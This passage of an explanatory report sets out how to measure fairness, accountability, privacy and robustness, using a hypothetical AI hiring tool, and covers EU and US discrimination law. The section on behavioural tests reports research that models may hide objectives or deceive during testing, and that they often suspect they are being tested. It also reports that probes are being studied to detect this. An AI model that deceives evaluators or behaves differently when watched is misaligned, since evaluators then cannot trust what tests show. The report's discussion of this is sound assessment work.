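| Social effects | Changes in who applies and who gets hired | Outcome: effects take years and have many causes | Long-term studies and impact assessments |
| Environmental effects | Electricity used per thousand applications | Threshold: people must weigh the cost against the benefit | Measurement, with suppliers' records |

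*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviewed 63 publications against the seven requirements of the High-Level Expert Group on AI. It found many metrics for fairness and technical robustness, a few for privacy and transparency, and none for human oversight, accountability, or societal and environmental well-being.

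Electricity use can be metered, so it is too strong to say that environmental impact has no metrics. The lack of metrics also partly reflects how McCormack and Bendechache define a metric, which is typically a figure calculated from interactions with an AI system. Such a figure could not show whether a manager answers for errors. They consider manual assessment unfit for the complexity of AI and treat the missing metrics as a gap for researchers to fill, but for some attributes a lack of research is not the only obstacle.

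### Contested concepts

Disagreement about what a concept means is the most familiar obstacle to measuring it, and probably the weakest. Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in several ways, some of which conflict. They argue that many disputes about fairness formulas are really disputes about values, and that the mathematics hides this from the people affected. Yet fairness has more metrics than any other requirement in McCormack and Bendechache's review. People can pick a definition, state it and measure against it. Someone who rejects the definition can then reject the conclusion without disputing the figures.

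Dignity is harder to measure, because people can agree on what it means without having a complete list of outcomes to count. Suppose a panel of past applicants agrees that it is degrading to spend an evening on an application and get an automatic rejection two minutes after sending it. The assessor can count these rejections, and a high count would refute a claim that the employer respects applicants' dignity. A count of zero would do little to support that claim, because the employer could degrade applicants in many other ways.

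Autonomy is similarly hard to measure. An assessor can record how many applicants ask for a person to read their application, but applicants may rarely ask either because they are content with the tool or because they worry that asking will count against them.

### Properties that belong to an institution

Accountability belongs to people and organisations, so a test of the system can cover only part of it. Several works from 2026 propose measures for AI agents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey mainly about safety and privacy, includes three. Decision coverage is the share of actions with complete records. Compliance verification is the share of actions that someone can check against the rules. The third measure covers how often people succeed in interrupting the agent and how quickly they step in after an alert. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark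 for agents that act in the physical world, such as robots, includes an "Operational Accountability Score" as one of its four groups of governance scores.

Such figures are useful. If the ranking tool keeps complete records for 4,800 of the 6,000 applications for twenty vacancies, its decision coverage is 80%, and nobody could properly investigate a complaint about any of the other 1,200. The compliance measure is more demanding because Qi and colleagues require evidence from the logs rather than the agent's own account of its reasons.

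Even if coverage reaches 100% and recruiters can always stop the tool, two problems that don't affect these figures may remain: the employer and the provider may blame each other after a wrongful rejection, and the person named in the contract may have no power to suspend the tool.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) describes accountability as an unsettled concept that works through relationships in which parties demand and give accounts. A log supplies material for an account, but somebody has to ask for the account and be able to act on it. The new metrics are therefore best used to test the preconditions for accountability. An assessor can use a low score to refute a claim of accountability, but after a high score still has to read the contract, interview the named person and find out what happened after the last complaint.

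Contestability also depends on the institution that handles appeals. If only 2% of appeals succeed, the original decisions may have been sound, or the reviewer may be upholding them without review. The assessor can tell which by submitting test appeals that ought to succeed.

### Rare, delayed and diffuse harm

Some harms are easy to define but hard to observe. Qi and colleagues report that many teams tolerate catastrophic events in safety-critical uses only at extremely low rates, such as less than 0.1% of high-risk test scenarios. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, an assessor needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. If one trial fails, the assessor needs about 4,700 trials in total.

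The ranking tool processes enough applications for this kind of test, but the assessor still has to recognise the failures. A fault that affects one application in a thousand would affect about six of the 6,000 applicants, and their rejections would look like all the others.

Assessors can create rare situations on purpose, for instance by submitting many applications with foreign diplomas. Qi and colleagues advise keeping the results of these stress tests separate from results under ordinary conditions. A stress test shows how the tool behaves in a difficult situation, but the assessor needs other data to estimate how often that situation will arise.

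More trials do not help measure delayed harm. Recruiters who use an AI screening tool may gradually lose the ability to judge applications themselves, and by the time anyone notices, the employer may have replaced both the recruiters and the tool. It would then be hard to tell what caused the decline.

Harm can also be hard to detect when it is spread across many organizations. If thirty employers buy the tool and it misreads the same applicant's diploma each time, the applicant is rejected thirty times, but each employer sees only one unremarkable rejection. The pattern would not appear in any single employer's data, although it might appear in the provider's. An assessor can at least ask whether the provider looks for such patterns across its customers.

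### Proxies that replace the concept

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes two proxies for human supervision, the share of AI outputs that a human reviewer modifies (the override rate) and the average time a reviewer spends on each case. Both belong to a conceptual framework that still needs empirical validation.

The override rate alone doesn't show how well recruiters catch the tool's errors. If recruiters correct 2% of its decisions, the tool may be wrong 2% of the time, with recruiters catching every error, or it may be wrong 10% of the time, with recruiters catching one error in five. An assessor can distinguish these cases by planting a known number of errors in the list and counting how many the recruiters correct.

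The ambiguity gets worse if the rate becomes a target. An employer that has to show a 5% override rate could tell recruiters to swap the applicants in 48th and 49th place. Jacobs and Wallach describe something similar in American schools. After districts used scores from models of teacher effectiveness to allocate resources and decide which teachers kept their jobs, schools manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test.

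Transparency is also often measured by a proxy. McCormack and Bendechache found that researchers frequently ask users how much they trust a system and treat higher trust as a sign of better explanations. But Mehrotra and colleagues distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, and a trust questionnaire measures only perceived trustworthiness. A fluent but false explanation could raise the score, and an explanation that makes recruiters trust an unfair hiring tool more does harm.

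An assessor can reduce these problems by changing the test cases each time and pairing every proxy with evidence the provider does not control. For the override rate, that evidence could be an interview with a recruiter whom the assessor, not the employer, has chosen.

### What behavioural tests can support

Even a valid measure supports only limited claims. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioural tests, which examine a model's outputs, are sufficient for narrow properties such as limits on demographic bias. Such tests can also show that a model has a particular capability, but they cannot rule out a hidden objective or deception. A model that hides such a property during testing produces the same results as a model without it, so more tests of the same kind do not settle the matter. This is a practical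 concern because recent models often suspect that they are being tested.

Tests of the ranking tool can support the claim that qualified women's success rate was at most five points below men's over twenty accounting vacancies. The claim that the tool is free from gender bias would cover every job, style of application and future version, so tests cannot support it. Seth and Sankarapu limit their argument to claims with serious consequences, and a simple scoring formula has no hidden objectives. But if the provider built the tool on a large language model, the assessor should ask whether even the narrow result would hold outside the test. Real past applications are better for that test than obviously artificial ones.

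Some people reply that good behavioural tests, combined with a structured safety argument, give usable limits on risk, as they do in aviation and medicine. Seth and Sankarapu agree for narrow claims. For broader claims, they answer that engineers understand the failures of aircraft and medical devices much better than those of AI systems, and that physics or chemistry limits what aircraft and medical products can do.

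Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model, using methods such as a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for patterns in the model's internal activity. They cite work in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Independent assessors generally lack the access this requires, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that methods for looking inside models are not yet mature enough to provide the evidence needed. Even a probe that misses only 1% of deceptive responses cannot prove that a model gives none.

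One proposal is for regulators to narrow the claims they ask developers to prove if a trial of these methods fails to produce reproducible evidence. An employer can already narrow such claims in its contract with the provider by replacing "free from bias" with wording that specifies the groups and jobs covered, the largest acceptable gap between groups, and the date of the next test.

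## Measuring fairness

Statistics are more useful for testing the claim that the ranking tool does not unjustifiably disadvantage women than for testing the other three claims about it. But there are several reasonable ways to measure fairness, and the same decisions can look fair by one measure and unfair by another.

Suppose the employer also uses the tool for its yearly trainee programme, and 1,200 men and 800 women apply. The tool selects 440 applications for the recruiters to read, and everyone else gets a rejection.

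### Four definitions

In the formulas below, S means that the tool selects an applicant, Q means that the applicant is qualified, and the vertical bar means "among". P(S | women) is therefore the share of women the tool selects.

- Demographic parity: women and men have the same selection rate. P(S | women) = P(S | men)
- Equal opportunity: qualified women and qualified men have the same chance of selection, which statisticians call the true positive rate. P(S | Q, women) = P(S | Q, men)
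- Equalised odds: equal opportunity holds, and unqualified women and men also have the same chance of selection, the false positive rate. P(S | not Q, women) = P(S | not Q, men)
- Equal precision: the selected women and the selected men are equally likely to be qualified. P(Q | S, women) = P(Q | S, men)

Only demographic parity doesn't require deciding who is qualified, so it is easy to compute. However, a tool could satisfy it by picking the best men and the same proportion of women at random. Partly because of this weakness, Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016).

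### Selection rates and the four-fifths guideline

The tool selects 300 of the men and 140 of the women. The rates are 25% and 17.5%, and their ratio is 0.70.

The best-known benchmark for this ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under these guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths (0.80) of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have needed to select twenty more women to reach 0.80.

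The assessor also needs to know how far chance could have moved the ratio. The usual method uses the ratio's natural logarithm, whose standard error here is the square root of 1/140 − 1/800 + 1/300 − 1/1,200, or 0.092. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of ln 0.70 and converting back gives a 95% interval from 0.585 to 0.838. The interval excludes 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap. But it includes 0.80, so the assessor has not established that the tool breaches the guideline in the long run. If the tool's long-run ratio were exactly 0.80, about 7% of rounds this size would produce a ratio of 0.70 or lower. Establishing a long-run breach would take about 3,600 applicants if the rates stayed the same.

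This uncertainty concerns how the tool will treat future applicants. For the 660 women it has just rejected, 0.70 is simply what happened.

The guideline is a rule of thumb that allows a smaller difference to count if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one not to count if the numbers are small. The result also depends on which outcome is compared. The tool rejects 75% of men and 82.5% of women, a ratio of 0.91, which sounds much better than the 0.70 ratio of their selection rates.

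### Adding who is qualified

Suppose a panel that has not seen the tool's selections reads all 2,000 applications and judges 480 men and 240 women to be qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,200 | 800 |
| Qualified | 480 | 240 |
| Share qualified (base rate) | 40% | 30% |
| Selected | 300 | 140 |
| Selected and qualified | 264 | 132 |
| Selected but unqualified | 36 | 8 |
| True positive rate | 55% | 55% |
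| False positive rate | 5% | 1.4% |
| Precision | 88% | 94.3% |

Equal opportunity holds exactly, because qualified women and men have the same success rate of 55% (264 out of 480 in one group and 132 out of 240 in the other). The tool therefore passes the assessor's original plan, which compares these two rates. Equalised odds fails, however, because an unqualified man is three and a half times as likely to be selected as an unqualified woman, so the tool seems to err in men's favour more often. Precision also differs, because a selected woman is more likely to be qualified than a selected man.

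### Why the metrics conflict

The provider cannot fix all of this at once for the employer as long as the base rates differ and the tool makes mistakes, and the proof is only a few lines long.

Take a group of N applicants of whom a share p is qualified. Write TPR for the true positive rate, FPR for the false positive rate and PPV for precision. The tool selects TPR × p × N qualified people and FPR × (1 − p) × N unqualified ones. By the definition of precision, the ratio of unqualified to qualified people among those selected is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Therefore:

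FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Rearranging gives the identity that Chouldechova used in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

For the men, 0.40/0.60 × 0.12/0.88 × 0.55 is 0.050. For the women, 0.30/0.70 × 0.057/0.943 × 0.55 is 0.014. Both match the table.

If women and men have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the last two factors are identical for both groups. The factor p / (1 − p) is 0.67 for men and 0.43 for women, so the false positive rates must differ unless the tool never selects an unqualified person or never selects a qualified one.

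The next table shows what each aim would require. The men's results stay the same and the women's true positive rate stays at 55%, so 132 qualified women are selected in every case.

| Aim, in addition to equal opportunity | Women selected | Of whom unqualified | Women's precision | Women's false positive rate | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the present result) | 140 | 8 | 94.3% | 1.4% | 0.70 |
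| Equal precision | 150 | 18 | 88% | 3.2% | 0.75 |
| Equalised odds | 160 | 28 | 82.5% | 5% | 0.80 |
| Demographic parity | 200 | 68 | 66% | 12.1% | 1.00 |

The tool could thus reach the four-fifths guideline by selecting twenty more unqualified women. No qualified woman would gain anything from that.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose the tool gives each applicant a probability of being qualified, calibrated in each group, so that 70% of the women with a score of 0.7 are qualified, and likewise for men. The average score in each group then equals its base rate p. Suppose also that the average score is x for qualified applicants and y for unqualified applicants in both groups. Then p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which rearranges to y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p). Since x and y are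 the same for women and men, the base rates must be equal too, unless the tool predicts perfectly, with x = 1 and y = 0.

Both papers followed a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported in 2016 that among people who did not reoffend, the score had labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that the score's precision was similar for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct. Because the two groups reoffended at different rates, an imperfect score could not have satisfied both sides.

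The theorems rule out only exact equality, though people sometimes think they rule out more. With equalised odds, the tool's precision would be 82.5% for women and 88% for men, and an employer might accept that difference.

### Choosing the metric

In *Ethical AI Governance*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) reviewed 34 papers on evaluation methods and concluded that even for fairness, where automated tools are most advanced, a person must decide what is fair for the use at hand. They also describe research on reducing age bias in job selection with two common toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. The researchers considered the process impractical because it took so much human effort.

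An assessor can choose between fairness measures by asking whom each kind of error harms. A hiring tool harms the qualified applicants it rejects but not the unqualified ones it accepts, so equal opportunity fits the assessor's claim best. A model that selects benefit claimants for investigation harms the people it wrongly selects, so the false positive rate matters much more. Demographic parity is the better guide when the assessor distrusts the judgement of who is qualified. Equal precision matters mainly to the employer, although recruiters may come to think badly of a group with low precision.

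The assessor should name the main metric in the plan written in advance, along with the other conditions for failure. The report should still give all four metrics.

### Groups and sample size

An acceptable selection rate for women overall can hide a low rate for some of them. Suppose 40 of the 240 qualified women are over fifty and the tool selects only 10 of them, or 25%. It selects 122 of the other 200, or 61%. The rate for all qualified women is still 55%, and a separate comparison by age might also look acceptable if the tool favours older men.

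Checking every combination of characteristics leaves too few people in each group for reliable estimates. Two sexes, three age bands, five ethnic groups and disability status make 60 combinations, with an average of 33 applicants in each. Even with 40 people, the 95% interval around an observed rate of 25% runs from about 14% to 40%. If the assessor tests all 60 combinations at the 5% level, about three will produce false alarms even if the tool treats everyone alike. It is more sensible to choose a few combinations in advance, on the advice of the panel of past applicants, and to treat any other disparity as a reason to collect more data.

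Small samples also make favourable results less certain. The tool's true positive rates are identical for men and women, but with 480 qualified men and 240 qualified women, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 7.7 points against women to 7.7 points in their favour. This round therefore cannot show that the tool stays within the five-point limit set in the assessor's plan. Data from all twenty accounting vacancies in the plan, which have about 2,000 qualified applicants in total, would narrow the margin of error to just under five points.

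### Missing data and doubtful labels

These measurements assume that the assessor knows which group each applicant belongs to. The provider may have removed names and photographs, and many employers never ask about ethnicity or disability. The employer can ask applicants to complete a voluntary form, but those who decline may differ from those who answer. Guessing sex from first names is easier but tends to make the tool look fairer than it is. If the guess is wrong for 10% of the women and 10% of the men, and the errors are unrelated to selection, the ratio of 0.70 appears as 0.76.

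An assessor can also test without personal data by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in a first name or a career break, and comparing the scores. The comparison shows whether that one feature changes the score, but not how many real applicants it affects.

Errors in deciding who is qualified are harder to spot. Suppose the panel shares the tool's prejudice and has marked sixty capable women as unqualified because of career breaks, and that the tool selected none of them. Then 300 women were actually qualified, and the tool selected 132 of them, or 44%. The selection rates that looked exactly equal are in fact eleven points apart. Hiding the ranking from the panel would not have prevented this, because the panel and the tool made the same mistake independently. This is the problem of construct validity again, and it affects every metric here except demographic parity.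 The assessor could ask a second panel, with different instructions about career breaks, to judge a sample of the same applications. If the proportion of women judged qualified changes a lot, the original finding of equal opportunity was not secure.

A model can show new biases on live cases after its developers have reduced the old ones, as Amsterdam's welfare model did. The assessor should therefore measure fairness again once the tool is in use.

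### Setting the threshold

Statistical methods cannot determine the largest acceptable gap. The panel of past applicants can discuss whether a limit is tolerable more easily if it is given as a number of people rather than a percentage. A limit of five points, for example, would mean that about twelve of the 240 qualified women lose their chance in this round. New York City's bias audit law requires employers to publish ratios but does not set a pass mark.

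The contract should also state who bears the uncertainty. It could require evidence that the gap is below five points, or only a lack of evidence that the gap is above five points. The trainee round meets only the second standard, which is weaker. Regardless of how its tool behaves, a small employer with few applicants will nearly always meet that weaker standard.

Finally, every figure here depends on the tool's cut-off. If recruiters read 600 applications next year instead of 440, all four metrics will change, so it is worth computing them at several cut-offs.

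### Why a metric cannot decide a discrimination case

Under EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people with a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, at a particular disadvantage. An employer can defend the practice by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that no metric can replace this test. They found no consistent rule in the case law of the European Court of Justice on whom to compare with whom, how large a disparity must be or what evidence proves it. Judges settle these points case by case. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), for example, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a condition for claiming unfair dismissal. The court thought that, on the face of it, the percentage of women was not considerably smaller,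 but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. A programmer cannot turn that reasoning into a fixed threshold. Justification is even harder to capture in a formula, since a court has to decide whether the employer really needs accountants with unbroken careers.

A fairness metric can show an investigator where to look even if it doesn't decide the case. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose conditional demographic disparity for this purpose. It compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the selected, within sets of similar applicants. Women make up 42% of the applicants the tool rejects and 32% of those it selects. Among qualified applicants, both shares are 33%, so there is no disparity. Among unqualified applicants, women are 45% of the rejected and 18% of the selected. A court would not find discrimination on these figures alone,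 but they give an investigator reason to read the applications of the 36 unqualified men the tool selected and find out why it selected them.

A large gap between a hiring tool's results for men and women can justify an inquiry, but the lack of one does not clear the employer. A woman whom the tool rejected because of her sex has a claim even if women as a group did well. An assessor's report should therefore state the measured gap without calling the tool lawful.

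### The AI Act and the draft European standard

The AI Act does not resolve this problem. The European Union explains in the recitals to the 2026 amendment that the duty to look for bias extends to biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law already prohibits, but the Act specifies no metric or threshold.

The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendment extends this permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The Commission had wanted to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but Parliament and the Council kept the stricter wording. The earlier safeguards still apply.

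The employer using the ranking tool can therefore now check its own results for bias by ethnic origin or disability. The change is sensible because a deployer can create bias that the provider never sees, for instance through its settings. The permission already applies, although the high-risk duties do not yet. Sex and age were never sensitive categories in EU data protection law, so the employer could always compare women and men under the ordinary rules. These rules do not require applicants to fill in the form.

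Providers hoped that a European standard would tell them what to measure. The candidate is prEN 18283, a draft that opened for public comment in October 2026. *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the project entry from the German standards body DIN, describes the standard's scope as the assessment and treatment of bias from data or from design choices in the algorithm. This includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their ...". If the provider and the employer both think that career breaks should lower a score, they may not consider the resulting gap unwanted, and applicants have no part in the specification.

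Comments may also arrive too late for the first edition. CEN and CENELEC (2025), two European standards bodies, adopted a temporary measure to speed up their AI standards. If a draft passes the public enquiry and they skip the formal vote, they will deal with comments in the next version. Even if the finished standard carries a presumption of compliance, this will cover the AI Act, not discrimination law. A woman whom the tool rejected could therefore still sue the employer, even if the tool's provider had followed every clause of the standard.

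### Disparate impact in the United States

"Disparate impact" is the American equivalent of indirect discrimination. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971, and in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law on discrimination at work. At trial, the applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that does less harm.

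The federal government has turned against the doctrine of disparate impact. In 2025, the president issued an executive order directing agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then ordered its field offices to close every investigation based on disparate impact by 30 September 2025, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

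The Justice Department went further in June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) declared the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths figure, unconstitutional. Its lawyers argued that liability for unequal results pushes employers to decide by race, and that a disparity should matter only when it points to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. They would also presume that selection procedures are job-related. Former EEOC leaders responded, according to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, that the Supreme Court has applied both parts of Title VII for years without finding a conflict, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence that no other justice joined. The former leaders seem to have the stronger argument on the burden of proof, since the statute requires the employer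 to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, and a presumption in the employer's favour would largely remove that requirement. But the opinion guides the executive branch, and courts have not yet settled the matter.

The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines. Ogletree Deakins found the withdrawal on the regulatory agenda, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The federal government's personnel office had already removed the guidelines from its hiring rules in July. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability under the statute will remain after the guidelines are withdrawn.

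If the employer used the ranking tool in the United States, a ratio of 0.70 would probably not prompt a federal investigation. A rejected woman could still sue and use the ratio as evidence. She could identify the practice responsible for the disparity more easily than most plaintiffs, because the tool makes its selection in a single, separate step.

Correcting the ratio can also create legal risk. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and cites a ruling that extends similar reasoning to sex. Selecting twenty more women to reach 0.80 would be easy to challenge. Dropping the penalty for career breaks would be easier to defend if the employer's records showed that the penalty does not predict job performance.

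The EEOC will also have less data of its own. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the agency voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year. The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that companies had misused the figures to favour some groups and that investigators can still subpoena them. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, replied that discrimination would become harder to prove. The loss is limited for a tool like this one because the reports counted employees, not applicants, and so never contained selection rates. Employers that want those rates still have to collect the data themselves.

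## Testing privacy, robustness, explanations and energy use

Assessors have many ready-made tests for some attributes and almost none for others. Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed a certification scheme with CertX, a Swiss certification company, and describe it in *AI Assessment in Practice*. They drew objectives from 38 standards, laws and guidance documents, then looked for technical methods to check those objectives. They catalogued 95 methods for transparency, explainability, reliability, robustness, safety and security, and chose 50 for testing.

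| Attribute | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Reliability, including robustness | 36 | 105 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Security | 5 | 17 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |

The means of compliance include processes and documents as well as technical tests. Human oversight has the most objectives, but Forster and colleagues report that it lacks established technical methods. They left fairness and data privacy for later versions, and the scheme's attributes do not include energy use. They tried the scheme on two image-recognition systems, one for skin lesions and one for vehicles on construction sites, so some of the methods may not suit a tool for processing job applications.

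The catalogue does not include privacy. Privacy measurements are nevertheless the most reliable of all, because a provider can sometimes prove a limit on how much information a model leaks.

### Privacy

Suppose the provider trained the ranking tool on 10,000 past applications. Models can retain traces of their training data, so someone with access to the tool might discover that a particular accountant had applied for another job, information her current employer might want.

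Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on this risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, explains the definition in its draft guidelines of December 2023. Take two datasets, D1 and D2, that differ only in one person's data, and a procedure M with some randomness in it, such as training a model. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outcomes S:

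P(M(D1) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D2) is in S)

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any outcome. If ε is 0, the data makes no difference, and the model can't learn anything from anyone. If ε is 1, no outcome is more than e (about 2.72) times as likely with that person's data as without it. Developers usually enforce this limit by restricting how far each training example can change the model and then adding random noise.

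The definition also limits an attacker who tries to work out whose data the provider used. The attacker's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people in the training data whom the attacker correctly names. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of outsiders whom the attacker wrongly names. "The attacker names this person" is one of the outcomes that the definition covers, so:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR

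*That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of the bound with an extra term, δ, for guarantees that allow a tiny chance of failure. When ε is 1, δ is 0 and the false positive rate is 1%, the true positive rate is at most 2.7%. On average, an attacker who wrongly names 100 of 10,000 outsiders can correctly name at most 272 of the 10,000 people in the training data. This limit holds for every possible attack, including those not yet invented.

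The limit weakens quickly as ε grows. At the same false positive rate, it is 7.4% when ε is 2 and 55% when ε is 4. When ε is above 4.6, the formula no longer rules out an attacker identifying everyone.

Experts disagree about which values are acceptable. NIST's draft describes 1 or less as conservative but notes that many organisations have used values up to 20. Five of the experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) considered 4 or less common or ideal, and another said that "above 10 is basically no privacy". *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) used about 13.4 for a medical model, on the grounds that values below 1 typically reduce such predictions to guesswork. At 13.4, the formula sets no limit on how many people in the training data an attacker could correctly identify, even if the attacker wrongly names only one outsider in 660,000.

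The best defence of a large ε is that the guarantee describes the worst case. Erlingsson and colleagues attacked a model with an ε of 10 and, at a false positive rate of 5%, identified only 7.8% of the members of its training set, although the guarantee would have allowed an attack to identify all of them. This defence is reasonable, but a provider who uses it is relying on the failed attack as evidence of privacy, because the proof rules out almost nothing.

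The reported ε also depends on the method of analysis. For one of their models, Erlingsson and colleagues obtained ε values of 125, 12.3 and 1 from three valid methods. The model was equally private each time, but the most refined method gave the tightest limit. An assessor comparing two products therefore needs to know the method and δ as well as ε.

Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, offer a more defensible way to choose a threshold. They start with how much an attacker may be allowed to learn and convert that limit into ε. If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the accountant's application is in the training data, and the employer wants to keep the attacker from becoming more than 60% sure, the odds may rise from 1 to at most 1.5. So ε can be no higher than the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41.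 If ε were 1, the attacker could become 73% sure. A works council or a panel of past applicants can discuss those percentages but would struggle to discuss ε itself.

A small ε can protect people less than it seems to if it covers only part of their data. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model trained with an ε of at most 2. That guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and each copy of a repeated sequence counts separately. If the ranking tool had the same guarantee and an application filled three sequences, ε for the whole application could reach 6, which guarantees no protection at a 1% false positive rate. Someone who had applied for several posts would have even less protection. The contract should therefore require a guarantee for each applicant, not each sequence.

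Privacy of this kind makes a model less useful. Sinha and colleagues found their model about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. On one trivia test it scored 11%, compared with 40% for a similar-sized Google model without the guarantee. The loss of accuracy may also be uneven. Gary Howarth, who helped write the final guidelines that NIST published in March 2025, says small groups stand out more and may need more noise. This could make the tool less fair by reducing its accuracy for disabled applicants, so the assessor should repeat the fairness tests after the noise is added.

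Differential privacy also permits inferences about a person from patterns in other people's data. The tool could learn from other people's applications that long commutes predict early resignations, then lower the accountant's score because of her address, without violating differential privacy.

### Attacking the model

Many providers have no such proof, so the assessor has to attack the model to look for leaks. In a membership inference attack, the assessor takes some applications from the training data and some similar ones that the provider did not use, then tries to tell the two groups apart using the tool's output. Models tend to fit their training examples better than new ones, so a very small error on an application suggests that the provider trained on it. In stronger attacks, the assessor also trains many reference models, with and without a given application, to learn how the output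 differs.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of the privacy risk. Suppose an attack identifies 50 of the 10,000 training members with certainty and guesses at random about the other members and 10,000 outsiders. Its accuracy is 50.1%, barely better than chance, but 50 people have lost their privacy. Researchers therefore usually report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) also describes as closer to the legal tests.

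Privacy should be tested separately for the people whose data is most exposed. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) compared defences on their most vulnerable records, using unusual or mislabelled examples known as canaries. One defence that looked among the most private across the whole dataset leaked the second most for these records. For the ranking tool, the assessor could add invented applicants with very unusual careers to the training data.

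A membership inference attack can refute a provider's claim about ε. Suppose the attack correctly identifies 400 of 10,000 training members and wrongly identifies 100 of 10,000 outsiders as members. The ratio is 4, so the true ε is probably at least ln 4, or 1.39. Allowing for chance lowers this limit to about 1.17. A provider that advertises an ε of 1 has therefore made a mistake, perhaps in its code.

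A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because the attack may have been poor. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, showed that strong attacks can work on language models with up to a billion parameters, where weaker ones had given unreliable results. But in practical settings the strong attacks scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sinha and colleagues tested for copying by giving their model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no copies, whereas all the earlier Gemma models, which lacked the guarantee, had produced some. Without the accompanying proof, that result would apply only to this way of extracting text.

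In its opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, also treats a successful defence against well-known attacks as evidence of resistance to those attacks only. Before a regulator accepts that a model is anonymous, the likelihood of obtaining anyone's personal data from it by reasonable means must be "insignificant", though the opinion gives no number. A low average leak is not a safe threshold in Europe either, because under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation (2026), an attack can succeed even if it works against only one person in a large dataset, provided that the attacker can tell which result to trust.

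### Robustness

A robust system keeps working when its inputs are disturbed. The assessor can submit 1,000 applications to the ranking tool twice, replacing some words with synonyms the second time, and count how many cross the cut-off between selection and rejection. If 30 do, the rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 4%.

No general standard establishes whether 3% is acceptable, but human judgement provides a useful comparison. Experienced recruiters can read both versions without knowing that they are pairs. If they change their own decisions in 5% of cases, the tool's 3% is easy to defend, but if they change only 1%, the provider needs to explain why the tool is less consistent.

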